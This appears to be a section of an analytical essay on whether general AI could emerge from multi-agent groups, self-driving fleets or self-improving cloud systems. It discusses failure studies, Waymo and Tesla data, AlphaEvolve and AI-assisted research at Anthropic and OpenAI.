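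Communication helps more when agents know different things. Suppose three agents each see a different coin, and the question is whether the number of heads is odd. Any two can only guess, because the third coin could change the answer, but all three together can answer with certainty. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi uses a version of this example to show that information can exist in a group without existing in any smaller part of it. A self-driving car could help a network in this way by reporting a flooded road that no other member had seen. But a single agent with access to all the reports would know just as much, so the advantage comes from sharing information rather than from having many agents.

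Even when agents hold different information, they may fail to combine it. In one of Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's own experiments, each agent received only part of the evidence for a question with four possible answers. Debating helped more than voting with a smaller budget, but the agents still did worse than random guessing.

### How errors spread in a group

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) collected more than 1,600 records of AI agents working in groups, using seven popular software frameworks, and sorted the failures into 14 types. About 44% of the failures came from the design of the system, such as unclear roles or agents repeating completed steps. Another 32% arose between agents, for example when one withheld information that another needed, and 24% came from poor checking of the result. Between 41% and 87% of runs failed, depending on the framework.

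These failure rates don't show that single agents would have done better. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* says that groups often improve very little on single agents, but it relies on other researchers' comparisons for this. Its own data are more useful for explaining failures. Engineers could presumably reduce many of these failures with clearer instructions and better checks.

Kim and colleagues estimate that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for agents under a coordinator. These figures come from the records of each run and measure the extra work that failures of coordination caused, not how often tasks failed. The proportion of tasks that ended in failure was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as high for groups as for single agents. The independent agents had no way to catch one another's mistakes, because the program that joined their answers didn't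 compare them or take a vote.

Agents that discuss a problem can correct each other's mistakes, but they can also talk each other out of correct answers. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied 3,211 failed runs on tasks that included medical questions, coding and finance. Many of the errors first appeared after the agents had seen one another's answers, and groups sometimes suppressed a correct answer that only a minority held. Because the researchers studied only failures, their results don't show how often discussion helped.

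Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gives a formula for when discussion does more harm than good. Let *p* be the proportion of agents that are right before a round of discussion, *a* the chance that a wrong agent switches to the right answer, and *b* the chance that a right agent switches to a wrong one. Afterwards, the proportion that are right is

*p*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *p*)*a*

This is lower than before if *p* is greater than *a*/(*a* + *b*). Suppose wrong agents correct themselves 30% of the time and right agents change to a wrong answer 10% of the time. The threshold is then 75%, so discussion would raise one group's accuracy from 60% to 66% but lower another's from 80% to 78%. The formula unrealistically assumes that an agent is as likely to switch when one colleague disagrees with it as when all of them do. Still, it suggests one reason discussion might help weak agents more than strong ones.

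### Larger and more varied groups

A patchwork AGI might contain thousands of agents, but these experiments used far smaller groups. Kim and colleagues tried up to nine agents and found that one of the weaker Gemini models did best with seven agents. The number of turns rose faster than the number of agents, and their fitted curve implies that ten agents would need about 157 turns for work that one agent does in seven turns. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that groups building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent with about eight members, though token use doesn't measure success.

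These results suggest that a large group can't work if every agent talks to every other agent. They don't rule out better ways of organising the group, and Kim and colleagues leave open whether large groups might start to specialise or form hierarchies by themselves. Hundreds of agents worked together in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but that was not a controlled comparison.

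Mixing different models should make shared errors less common, but it has had little benefit so far. In Kim and colleagues' small test of web research, mixed groups under a coordinator scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than groups made up only of the stronger model. Mixed groups that debated as equals scored 2 points higher, and the researchers attribute most of that gain to the stronger model in each group. If one member is much better than the rest, the others may add more mistakes than new ideas.

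### The ARC-AGI-2 results of February 2026

Two results on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark in February 2026 appeared to allow a direct comparison between a composite system and a single model. In each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The solver gets two guesses. On 3 February, the organisers announced a score of 72.9% for a composite system built by Johan Land, an independent researcher. The best score for a single commercial model was then 54.2%, by GPT-5.2 Pro. On 12 February, an upgraded version of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think reportedly reached 84.6%.

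In *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2*, Land (2026) describes his system, which made up to 29 separate attempts at each puzzle. GPT-5.2 made up to 21 of these, Gemini 3 up to seven and Claude Opus 4.5 one. The models treated the grids as text in some attempts and as pictures in others, and in the rest they wrote a program to transform the grids. Three more copies of GPT-5.2 then read and judged all the attempts, including the reasoning. The system therefore mostly used one model many times, and the models making the attempts did not communicate with one another.

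The system cost $38.99 per task, about 20 times as much as GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting, which scored 52.9% for $1.90. Land didn't test GPT-5.2 alone with 20 times the budget, so the 20-point difference doesn't show that combining different models helped.

On the public puzzles, the system solved 128 of 167 test grids. Land's figures imply that a simple vote over the same attempts would have solved 120, and that the judges added the other eight, one of them by constructing a new answer. Most of the system's success thus seems to have come from making many attempts in different formats. The judges were most useful when the majority was wrong. In one case, 20 attempts had settled on two wrong answers, but the judges included the only correct attempt among their two guesses.

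The answer that the judges constructed is the closest this experiment came to a group solving a problem that no member could. All 29 attempts were wrong, but some read the grid's layout correctly and others read its symbols correctly, and the judges combined the two. Even so, another attempt by GPT-5.2 might have succeeded.

The system also made the kind of shared error that voting can't correct. On a fairly simple puzzle, the first eight attempts all assumed that a colour key worked as it had in the examples, but the key was reversed. The system treated their agreement as a sign of success and stopped early.

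The Deep Think result is weak evidence that single models overtake composites in general. Land submitted his system on 15 December 2025, almost two months before Google announced the upgraded model. An earlier preview of Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored 45.1%, far below his system. The upgraded model therefore overtook a composite of older models, which fits Shah's prediction that integrated systems take over from assembled ones as resources grow. But nobody had compared the upgraded model with a composite built from it. Land expects his method to score higher with better models, but to beat the best of them by a smaller margin.

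It is also unclear whether Deep Think should count as a single model. Google says it explores several hypotheses in parallel before it answers, and Land's system did something similar from outside the models it used. The same problem affects a score of 54.0% in the February rankings. Land attributes it in his text to Gemini 3 Pro alone, but in his table he credits Poetiq, a company that had built a system around Gemini to refine its answers.

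## Evidence from self-driving cars in use

Companies now run thousands of driverless cars, so we can compare arguments about driving and general intelligence with the cars' record. If driving were a path to general intelligence, we might see signs of it at the companies with the most driving data. For example, their cars might need less and less human help, or developers might start using driving models for unrelated work.

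### Driverless cars at the end of 2026

Waymo runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States. It had about 4,000 vehicles in October, according to UA.News' *Waymo aims for 20,000 robotaxis by end of 2027* (2026). UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities* reports that it serves 15 markets and provides more than 500,000 paid rides a week. By Waymo's own count (2026), its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June. They add about 50 million more each quarter, according to El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026).

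Tesla's figures are smaller and harder to interpret. *Robotaxi Tesla* (TecnoAndroid, 2026) reports that Tesla's taxis drove 3.1 million miles without a human driver between 22 January and 18 October 2026. On 2 December Tesla claimed more than 10 million "autonomous" miles, but *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* (Kothari) points out that this total may include miles with a human supervisor or tests before the paid service began. Growth has been fast in any case. *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’* (Compton, 2026) put the unsupervised total at only 380,000 in July.

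Counts of Tesla's vehicles vary too. Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) found 1,507 Teslas and 1,321 Waymos on the Texas register of driverless vehicles on 17 November. But a registered car isn't necessarily carrying passengers. Hale's *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas* (2026) reports that by 26 November the register included 1,107 Cybercabs, Tesla's two-seat taxis without a steering wheel, but riders had spotted only 518 of them.

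| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles | About 4,000 (October 2026) | More than 1,300 (December 2026, outside estimate) |
| Miles without a human driver | Over 270 million by the end of June 2026 | 3.1 million from 22 January to 18 October 2026 |
| Driverless service | 15 US markets | Eight cities in Texas and Florida |
| Remote human help | 4.9 stops per 1,000 miles in California | No driverless miles in California to compare |

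The list of Tesla's cities comes from the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala (2026), which notes that Tesla still supervises its cars in the San Francisco area. Both companies choose where their cars operate, so neither service is close to Level 5.

California's data on remote help is the most useful for judging how independent the cars are. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's staff helped stopped cars 161,824 times over 33.3 million miles in the third quarter of 2026. That is about once every 206 miles, or nearly 50 times as often as the hypothetical fleet that called for help every 10,000 miles. Some of these stops may have needed only brief advice.

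Even at this rate, human help is affordable. If each stop took five minutes, Waymo would need about 147 hours of human attention a day in California, or roughly 18 eight-hour shifts. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat* (Herger, 2026) cites a Bloomberg estimate that Waymo has more than 2,100 cars in San Francisco and Los Angeles alone. With one remote shift for every hundred or so cars, Waymo would have little reason to pay for general intelligence to replace its remote workers.

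The cars received as much help per mile as in the previous quarter, but their collision rate fell to 6.0 per million miles, the lowest in the seven quarters for which Hubbard has comparable data. Two quarters are too few to establish a trend, especially because Waymo was expanding and returning to freeways at the time. But they show that a fleet can get better at avoiding collisions without becoming more independent.

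In November 2026, Waymo's cars mishandled situations that people handle easily. Сега's *Waymo спря безпилотните таксита след инциденти* (2026) reports that on 5 November three of them drove into an active construction zone on a California freeway. The next day, another tried to get round police cars that were holding back traffic. California banned Waymo from its freeways, and Waymo suspended freeway rides in every market. A similar incident had occurred in May, and Waymo had resumed freeway driving only at the end of July, after a pause of more than two months.

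These incidents support the premise that driving everywhere requires some understanding of people, since a human driver would see at once what the police were trying to do. But Waymo's response supports the main objection to the argument. It took its cars off the freeways and kept selling rides on city streets, where they didn't need that understanding as much.

Waymo's record also shows that cars can be safer than people on average while misunderstanding things that hardly any person would. El Español reports that Waymo's cars have 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo supplied the data, but the point would hold even if the advantage were much smaller.

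### How a fleet learns

Waymo describes its fleet learning in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) and in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). The process has five steps:

1. The cars record their drives, and a program that Waymo calls the Critic searches the recordings for poor driving.
2. Other software labels what happened and generates a better way to handle each situation.
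3. Engineers retrain the driving model on these corrected examples.
4. They test the new model in simulated traffic, where the Critic checks whether the fault has gone.
5. If the new model passes a safety review, Waymo sends it to the cars.

Waymo also trains the model by reinforcement learning inside the simulator, where it can try actions that would be dangerous on a road. The simulated traffic reacts to what the model does. If the model brakes suddenly, the simulated car behind brakes too, whereas in a recording it would carry on.

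Drexler uses self-driving cars to contrast pooled learning with human learning. People mostly have to learn from their own experience, but a fleet can pool what all its cars record. A fleet of *N* cars can therefore gather a given amount of experience in 1/*N* of the time one car would need. Waymo's roughly 4,000 cars drive about 50 million miles in three months, which would take one car about 1,000 years at the same rate.

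The training cost per car falls in the same way, because the company trains one model and copies it to every car. Each car's risk of making a new kind of error also falls. If engineers fix each new kind of error as soon as one car makes it, a particular car's chance of being the first to make it is at most 1/*N*, or one in 4,000 for Waymo's fleet. In practice, fixes take time, as the repeated trouble on freeways suggests.

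However, a larger fleet speeds up only the gathering of experience. Suppose engineers need a million miles of new recordings, which Waymo's fleet can supply in about two days, and then spend 60 days on training, testing and approval. Doubling the fleet would shorten the cycle from 62 days to 61. The 60-day figure is made up, but the 1/*N* rule will have little effect for any company whose cars already record more than its engineers can process.

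More miles also don't guarantee better driving. Tesla's customers had driven over 10 billion miles with its Full Self-Driving software by June 2026, according to figures Musk gave in an interview reported in 吴 (2026), *马斯克最新访谈*. That is about 37 times Waymo's driverless total, although Tesla's software requires its users to supervise it. Tesla still had the smaller driverless service, which suggests that the quantity of data isn't what matters most. Waymo argues that there is no substitute for miles without a human driver, because a supervisor may correct problems before the system has to handle them. But Waymo has a commercial interest in saying so, and the two companies use different sensors, so we can't tell from this comparison why Tesla's driverless service started later.

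For the question of generality, the 1/*N* rule changes little, because a larger fleet still records only driving.

### The limits of a car's computer

A self-driving car is an unlikely place for intelligence to grow, partly because its model stays the same between updates and must be small enough to run in the vehicle. Waymo trains large "teacher" models that are too big to run in a car, then uses distillation to train smaller "student" models to reproduce what the teachers do. The students, which run in the cars, can inherit much of the teachers' driving skill but have less capacity for anything else.

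Electricity also limits how much computing a car can do. A typical electric car uses about 250 watt-hours per mile, which is 7.5 kilowatts at an average of 30 miles an hour. Adding a one-kilowatt computer would reduce its range by about 12%. As 吴 explains, Tesla therefore trains its models in data centres, largely on Nvidia's chips, and is designing its own chip, AI5, to run them in cars and robots. Musk's targets for AI5 are two to three times the performance per watt of Nvidia's chips when running models, at about a tenth of the cost.

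A car also has to respond quickly. At 65 miles an hour it travels 29 metres a second, so if a model took two seconds to answer, the car would travel 58 metres in the meantime. Waymo found that models that take in pictures and text are good at reasoning about a scene but are too slow to control a car and have poor spatial understanding. It therefore uses a fast system for steering and braking and a slower one for advice. If a vehicle is on fire ahead but the lanes beside it are clear, the fast system might drive on, while the slow one can suggest turning round.

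In Waymo's cars, separate software checks every path the driving model proposes and can reject one that breaks a traffic law or risks a collision. People also review how each new model behaves in tests before its release. If a driving model somehow developed an unplanned ability, these checks would probably treat any effect on its driving as a fault.

None of this limits the teacher model in the data centre, which can be as large and slow as the company can afford. If one of a driving company's models became general, it would probably be this one. Training it only to drive would still do little to develop other abilities, but engineers can give it broader knowledge from another source, as Waymo has done.

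### General-purpose models in driving systems

Waymo began in 2009 as a Google project and at first used many small models, such as one to find pedestrians and another to tell when a light had turned green. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) describes Waymo's gradual move to fewer, larger models. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026) shows that the current system has three main parts. One combines sensor readings, another interprets camera images with the help of language, and a third uses the output of both to predict traffic and plan a path.

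The part that uses language got much of its knowledge from Gemini, which Waymo used to train it. Waymo then adapted it to driving so that it could interpret events that are rare on the road. Waymo had taken a similar approach with EMMA, its experimental driving model.

Waymo's simulator is also built on a general model, Google DeepMind's Genie 3 (Waymo, 2026). Both are world models, which predict how a scene will unfold. Genie 3 had already been trained on a huge and varied collection of videos. Waymo trained it further to produce lidar readings as well as images, and engineers can now use it to simulate a tornado, a flooded street or an elephant in the road.

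The elephant example is good evidence of what driving data lacks. Waymo had nearly 200 million driverless miles when it introduced this simulator, more than any other company in the United States, but it still used general video to simulate events its cars had never encountered. Waymo contrasts this approach with the usual industry practice of training simulators only on road recordings.

Other companies also use general-purpose models. Nvidia built its driving model Alpamayo-R1 (2025) on Cosmos-Reason, its own model for reasoning about physical scenes. It had made an early version of Cosmos-Reason by further training a general-purpose Qwen model. Wayve, a British driving company, trained its world model GAIA-1 (2023) on 4,700 hours of driving in London, but used Google's language model T5 to interpret written instructions. A year later, its LINGO-2 combined a driving model with a language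 model so the car could explain what it was doing.

Tesla relies more on its own data. Ashok Elluswamy, its head of AI, said in 2025 that its network takes in the equivalent of about two billion tokens of video and other readings and reduces them to two tokens, the next steering and acceleration commands. Tesla has also added Grok, the general-purpose model from Musk's company xAI, as a voice assistant.

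In all these cases, cars gain abilities from general-purpose models. The reverse would be a laboratory building a general-purpose model from the weights of a driving model. Tesla has come closest by reusing methods from its cars for Optimus, its humanoid robot. Elluswamy has shown Tesla's learned simulator generating scenes for the robot as well as for cars. This extends the technology to another physical machine, which is still far from building a general-purpose model.

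Driving data has contributed to broader models in a smaller way. About 11% of the video clips used to train Nvidia's first Cosmos world models showed driving, and others showed hands, people and nature. This is an example of resource supply, and there may be others that the public doesn't know about. Alphabet owns both Waymo and Google DeepMind and could train Gemini on Waymo's recordings without announcing it.

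Waymo's use of Gemini is weaker evidence against generalisation from driving than it first appears. Gemini was already available, and adapting a finished model is much cheaper than waiting for one to develop broad knowledge from driving, even if that were possible. But the choice does show that a company with enormous amounts of driving data expects to get general knowledge at a reasonable price from a model like Gemini.

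General-purpose models haven't replaced the rest of the driving system either. Waymo's software chief, Thirumalai, told Axios that even models with trillions of weights make things up, and that a car can't undo a mistake by refreshing the page.

### Musk's claim that Tesla will make AGI

On 4 March 2026, Musk predicted on X that Tesla would be among the companies that achieve AGI and "probably the first to make it in humanoid/atom-shaping form". The News International's *Elon Musk* (2026) takes "atom-shaping" to mean manipulating matter at the level of atoms. A simpler reading is that it means AI that makes and moves things. In the interview that 吴 describes, Musk contrasts bits, the units of information in software, with atoms, by which he means physical things such as parts moving through a factory.

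The claim is about Tesla, and it could come true without any help from driving software, for instance if the cars supplied only money.

*Elon Musk Claims Tesla Will Be Among First to Achieve AGI* (Kanchwala, 2026) sets out the case that the cars matter more than this. Tesla's millions of vehicles continually record the three-dimensional world, and laboratories that work mainly with text can't easily get such data. Optimus would use the same AI infrastructure that Tesla built for driving, and the two products will share the AI5 chip. On this view, the car is Tesla's first robot, and what it learns about the physical world will help Optimus, the second.

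A comparison with children makes the case more plausible. Yann LeCun, who disagrees with Musk about how close AI is to superintelligence, has estimated that a four-year-old has taken in about 10<sup>14</sup> bytes through the eyes, roughly as much data as all the text used to train a large language model. Children learn a great deal about how the world works before they can read. If they can learn so much by seeing, an AI might also learn a lot from billions of miles of driving video.

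But besides watching things, a child picks them up, drops them, hears people talk about them and asks questions. A self-driving car sees the world mainly from the road, can affect it only by moving, and is trained only to drive well.

吴's more specific objection is that skill at driving doesn't simply transfer to humanoid robots. A robot has to balance, control how hard it grips, use its hands and cope with many kinds of task, and driving provides no practice in any of these. A car's recordings may help a robot recognise a door or predict where a person is walking, but the robot can't learn from them how hard to grip an egg.

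Optimus is a better candidate for general intelligence than the cars. If Tesla trained it to do thousands of jobs in homes and factories, it would benefit from a much wider range of knowledge. It might need to read labels, follow spoken instructions and work out why a machine had stopped. Tesla could get that language ability from a model like Grok, which xAI didn't build from driving software. A humanoid AGI made this way might get its general knowledge from text and its manual skills from robot data, with the cars contributing relatively little beyond chips, engineers and money.

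Musk's prediction has no deadline, but Tesla could test part of the case for it now. It could start one copy of Optimus's network from weights trained on driving, another from a general video model and a third from random weights, then teach all three the same household jobs. If the first copy learned much faster than the other two, that would be evidence that driving data substantially helps the robot. The test would still provide little evidence about whether driving data helps with mathematics or law.

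### Parked cars as a data centre

On an earnings call in October 2025, Musk suggested that Tesla could use its idle cars for AI inference. He imagined a fleet of 100 million cars, each with about a kilowatt of computing power, for a total of 100 gigawatts. Each car already has a power supply and a cooling system, so Tesla wouldn't have to build them.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI data centres, ranked Colossus 2 as the largest in operation in September 2026, at about 946 megawatts. Musk's hypothetical fleet would have about 106 times as much power. Power is only a rough measure of computing ability, because chips differ in how much computing they do per watt and data centres also use electricity for cooling.

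Tesla has millions of cars, not the 100 million Musk describes, and most have less powerful computers than he describes. Matching Colossus 2 would take 946,000 cars running at a kilowatt each. If only one car in five were parked, plugged in, online and available with its owner's consent at any moment, the fleet would need 4.7 million cars, or nearly 24 million if each could supply only 200 watts.

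Owners would want payment too. Drawing one kilowatt for ten hours costs $1.70 at 17 cents a kilowatt-hour, and at that rate a car that wasn't plugged in would drain a 75-kilowatt-hour battery in about three days. The plan also competes for parked cars with Tesla's taxi service, which now runs day and night, though many taxis would probably be idle in the early hours.

Inference suits such a fleet fairly well because separate questions don't depend on one another, so one car can answer a question about cooking while another translates a letter. Sending a 20-kilobyte question and answer over a 20 Mbit/s connection would take less than a hundredth of a second. Downloading a model with 10 billion one-byte weights would take a little over an hour, and the car could then use it for weeks.

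The best models are much too large for one car. Several cars could each hold part of a model, but they would have to pass intermediate results along for every token. If 20 cars each added a delay of 30 milliseconds, a 500-token answer would take five minutes. In 2022, the Petals project ran a language model with 176 billion weights on ordinary computers connected over the internet, at about one token a second. That is fast enough for some jobs, but most customers would prefer a data centre. Many would also object to having private documents processed in a stranger's car.

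Training is far harder to divide among cars. In the usual method, many machines hold copies of the model, and each computes an update to the weights from its own share of the data. The machines must combine these updates before the next step. If a model has a trillion weights at two bytes each, one full update is 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Sending it over a car's 20 Mbit/s connection takes 800,000 seconds, or about nine days, so sending the updates for a training run of 100,000 steps would take about 2,500 years. At 400 Gbit/s, a speed available inside data centres, sending one update takes 40 seconds.

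Researchers have found ways to reduce this traffic. In 2023, a Google DeepMind team led by Arthur Douillard introduced DiLoCo, in which each group of machines trains alone for hundreds of steps before sharing its accumulated changes. With eight groups, DiLoCo did as well as ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. Later versions also send each number in four bits instead of the 16 in the example above. With both savings, the example would need 200 exchanges instead of 100,000, and each upload would take 2.3 days, for a total of about 15 months.

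That would be slow but no longer absurd. Memory is the larger obstacle. DiLoCo requires each group to hold the entire model, and 2 terabytes is far more than any current car's computer can hold. A group could consist of many cars, but they would then have to exchange data constantly over the same slow connections. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used a version of DiLoCo to train a model with 10 billion weights across several countries, but on powerful data-centre machines with much faster links.

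Reinforcement learning may be a more realistic way for cars to contribute to training. Much of the computing is inference, in which the model attempts problems, and the attempts are short pieces of text. Cars could generate them overnight and send them to a data centre, which would update the weights and occasionally send out a new copy. Prime Intellect trained a model in roughly this way in 2025, with many separate contributors. A fleet that did the same for a future general-purpose model would be supplying computing power, and how much that mattered would depend on whether the developer could have rented the same amount elsewhere.

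## Evidence from cloud systems in use

Developers already train and run their AI models in cloud data centres, and they have started using those models to improve the data centres, the chips and the next models. Parked cars could contribute much less, at best some spare computing power.

### Software that improves its own data centre

The best-documented example is AlphaEvolve, an agent that uses Google's Gemini models to write and improve computer programs. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the process:

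1. A programmer gives AlphaEvolve instructions, a first version of the program, and an evaluator, which is a separate program that scores each attempt.
2. AlphaEvolve takes earlier attempts from a database and asks Gemini to change them.
3. The evaluator runs the new versions and scores them.
4. The best ones go into the database, and the cycle repeats.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports gains from this process in several parts of Google's computing. AlphaEvolve found a simple rule for Borg, the software that assigns jobs to machines in Google's data centres. The rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's computing power worldwide. AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary parts from a circuit in an upcoming TPU, Google's AI chip. It found a better way to divide up a large matrix multiplication that Gemini relies on, which made the multiplication 23% faster and shortened Gemini's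 training by 1%.

The last result is a feedback loop, because Gemini helped to speed up its own training. But the two percentages imply that this multiplication took only about 5% of the training time, so even if AlphaEvolve had made it instantaneous, training would have been only about 5% shorter.

The scheduling gain is also small compared with how fast AI companies add chips. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* cites an estimate that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022. If Google's computing power grew at that rate, new machines would add another 0.7% in about two days. The saving is still worth a lot of money, and it applies to the new machines too.

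Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes much wider use a year later. Engineers now regularly use AlphaEvolve to design TPUs. In two days it found better rules for what to keep in a computer's fast memory, a job that had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Google Cloud offered AlphaEvolve to selected customers in December 2025 and to all customers in July 2026 (Vuskovic and Nawalgaria 2025). AlphaEvolve is a cloud service that helps other companies, as well as Google, build AI.

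Google DeepMind chose to publish these successes, so they don't show how often AlphaEvolve fails. Its 2025 results in mathematics are more informative. When the developers tried it on more than 50 open problems, it matched the best known solution in about 75% of cases and improved on it in 20%.

AlphaEvolve works only on problems where a program can score the answer. A program can time a matrix multiplication, for example, but none can reliably score a decision about what to research next. Even setting up a suitable problem can take a lot of work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), which examines how people use AlphaEvolve for mathematics, describes experts who spent many months discovering constraints they hadn't thought to specify.

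The software that runs the data centre has not become more general. Borg now uses a better rule for assigning jobs, but the rule is one that engineers can read, and it doesn't learn. The general ability in this loop belongs to Gemini. AlphaEvolve is therefore evidence for research automation by a general-purpose model, but not for the idea that a scheduler or cooling controller could become general.

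### When a feedback loop feeds itself

A loop like this could have a small total effect or a very large one. Suppose the first round of improvement yields a gain *g*, and each later round yields a fraction *r* of the gain before it. The total is

*g* + *rg* + *r*²*g* + … = *g*/(1 − *r*)

as long as *r* is less than 1. If *r* is 0.3, the total is about 1.4 times the first gain. If *r* is 0.9, the total is 10 times the first gain. If *r* is 1 or more, the total has no limit.

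*r* also affects how long the gains take to arrive. At *r* = 0.3, the first two rounds provide 91% of the total gain. At *r* = 0.9, reaching 91% takes 23 rounds, or eleven and a half years if each new model takes six months. A company midway through that period would see one improvement after another and might easily conclude that they would never end.

The size of the first gain doesn't affect whether the loop has a limit. Doubling *g* from 1% to 2% doubles the total, but at *r* = 0.3 the total is still under 3%. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) makes a similar point with a "reproduction number", like the number of people each patient infects in an epidemic. If the number is above 1, improvements compound from one development cycle to the next. More productive research can speed up progress without raising the number above 1, so rapid progress alone isn't evidence of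 a self-amplifying loop.

Two opposing forces determine *r*. Better AI is better at finding improvements, but the easiest ones are found first, which leaves harder ones. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. A robot that can reach only the lower branches will soon run out of apples to pick. For the loop to continue, the apples it has picked must help to build a taller robot.

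METR tested AI agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, after people had already found most of the easy improvements. The Decoder reports that 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times as fast, an average of about 4% each. METR estimated that a further 1% took people about 16 hours of work, most of it on ideas that failed. METR gave six AI models a version that was already highly optimised and let them spend up to $10,000 on computing, but they made only small contributions.

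Nobody outside Google can calculate *r* for AlphaEvolve, because Google DeepMind has published the gains but not how much each one improved the next version of AlphaEvolve. Shortening Gemini's training by 1% probably did very little to help AlphaEvolve find the next saving. AlphaEvolve did more in 2026 than in 2025, but it also had newer Gemini models, and it may have contributed only a little to those models.

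### Models that help to build their successors

AlphaEvolve improves individual programs. The agents that Anthropic and OpenAI use in their own research do a wider range of work, including writing code, running experiments and finding out why a training run crashed. Both companies have published measurements of this work, but outsiders mostly can't check them.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's main codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that a model called Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could have without AI.

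In September 2026, Anthropic published another measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. It rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), also from September, announced that the company had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of an agent's running time as a workday.

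| Measure | Result | Why it may mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's new code written by Claude | Over 80% in May 2026 | Some code matters far more than the rest |
| Code per Anthropic engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level | More code isn't always more progress |
| Anthropic researchers' estimates of their own output | About 4 times as much with AI | People tend to overestimate the benefit |
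| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development led by Claude | 26% in August 2026 | Anthropic's own models made the ratings |
| Agent time at OpenAI per human workday | 3.1 workdays | Running time includes failed work |
| Successful 4–8 hour tasks at OpenAI that needed human intervention | Over half | People may give agents harder tasks as the agents improve |

eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the figure of 3.1 workdays measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. An agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds as much to the total as one that makes a discovery in the same time. Use of agents has certainly grown. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on agents stays near zero in February and reaches about $600 by late August. Willison guesses that the steep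 rise from late July came when staff got access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra.

Anthropic's 26% is also ambiguous because it could reflect either additional research or projects that Claude took over from people. Suppose people led 99 of every 100 projects in February. If they still lead those 99 and Claude now leads 26% of the total, Claude must be leading about 35 projects, and the company is doing about a third more research. But if Claude has taken over projects that people would otherwise have led, the total may not have changed.

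Some of Anthropic's other tests measure research ability more directly. With each model release, Anthropic gives the new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that the multiple depends on how inefficient the starting program is and that it isn't a real-world training speed-up. The starting program's inefficiency explains how agents could achieve a 52-fold improvement here and almost nothing in the speedrun, where people had already found most of the savings.

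Anthropic also had a group of Claude agents research how well a weak model could supervise a stronger one. The expected results ranged from the weak model's own performance to the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of this gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents designed all the experiments, but people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

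### Whether AI research is speeding up

The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the document on abilities and risks that Anthropic published with the model in September 2026, found no sustained AI-driven doubling in the pace of progress in AI research. This is compatible with all the figures above, because agents can make coding much faster without speeding up research as a whole by the same factor. If engineers wrote code eight times as fast and nothing else changed, research would go twice as fast only if coding had previously taken up 57% of the time.

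Anthropic has found that people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it. Its staff also have more ideas and projects than they can pursue. Researchers at OpenAI now ask colleagues for technical help less often, partly because they use agents. But OpenAI expects the tasks hardest to automate to become the bottlenecks, and computing power may become a tighter limit as other obstacles disappear.

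An interruption to OpenAI's work showed how much its researchers value computing power. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted where staff could run Astra because the model might have had dangerous hacking abilities. In the following week, the computing power assigned to Astra-class models in the reinforcement-learning work that OpenAI analysed fell by a further 59.2%. Other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power. Researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting for machines, so giving them more ideas might not have helped much.

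Models also still have difficulty choosing what to work on. In one test, Anthropic collected 129 moments when a staff member had taken a research session in an unhelpful direction, and asked models what they would have done next. A Claude model that knew how the session had turned out preferred the best model's suggestion to what the person had done 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. The increase suggests progress in judgement, but Anthropic had deliberately picked moments when people chose badly. At another 127 moments, when people had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

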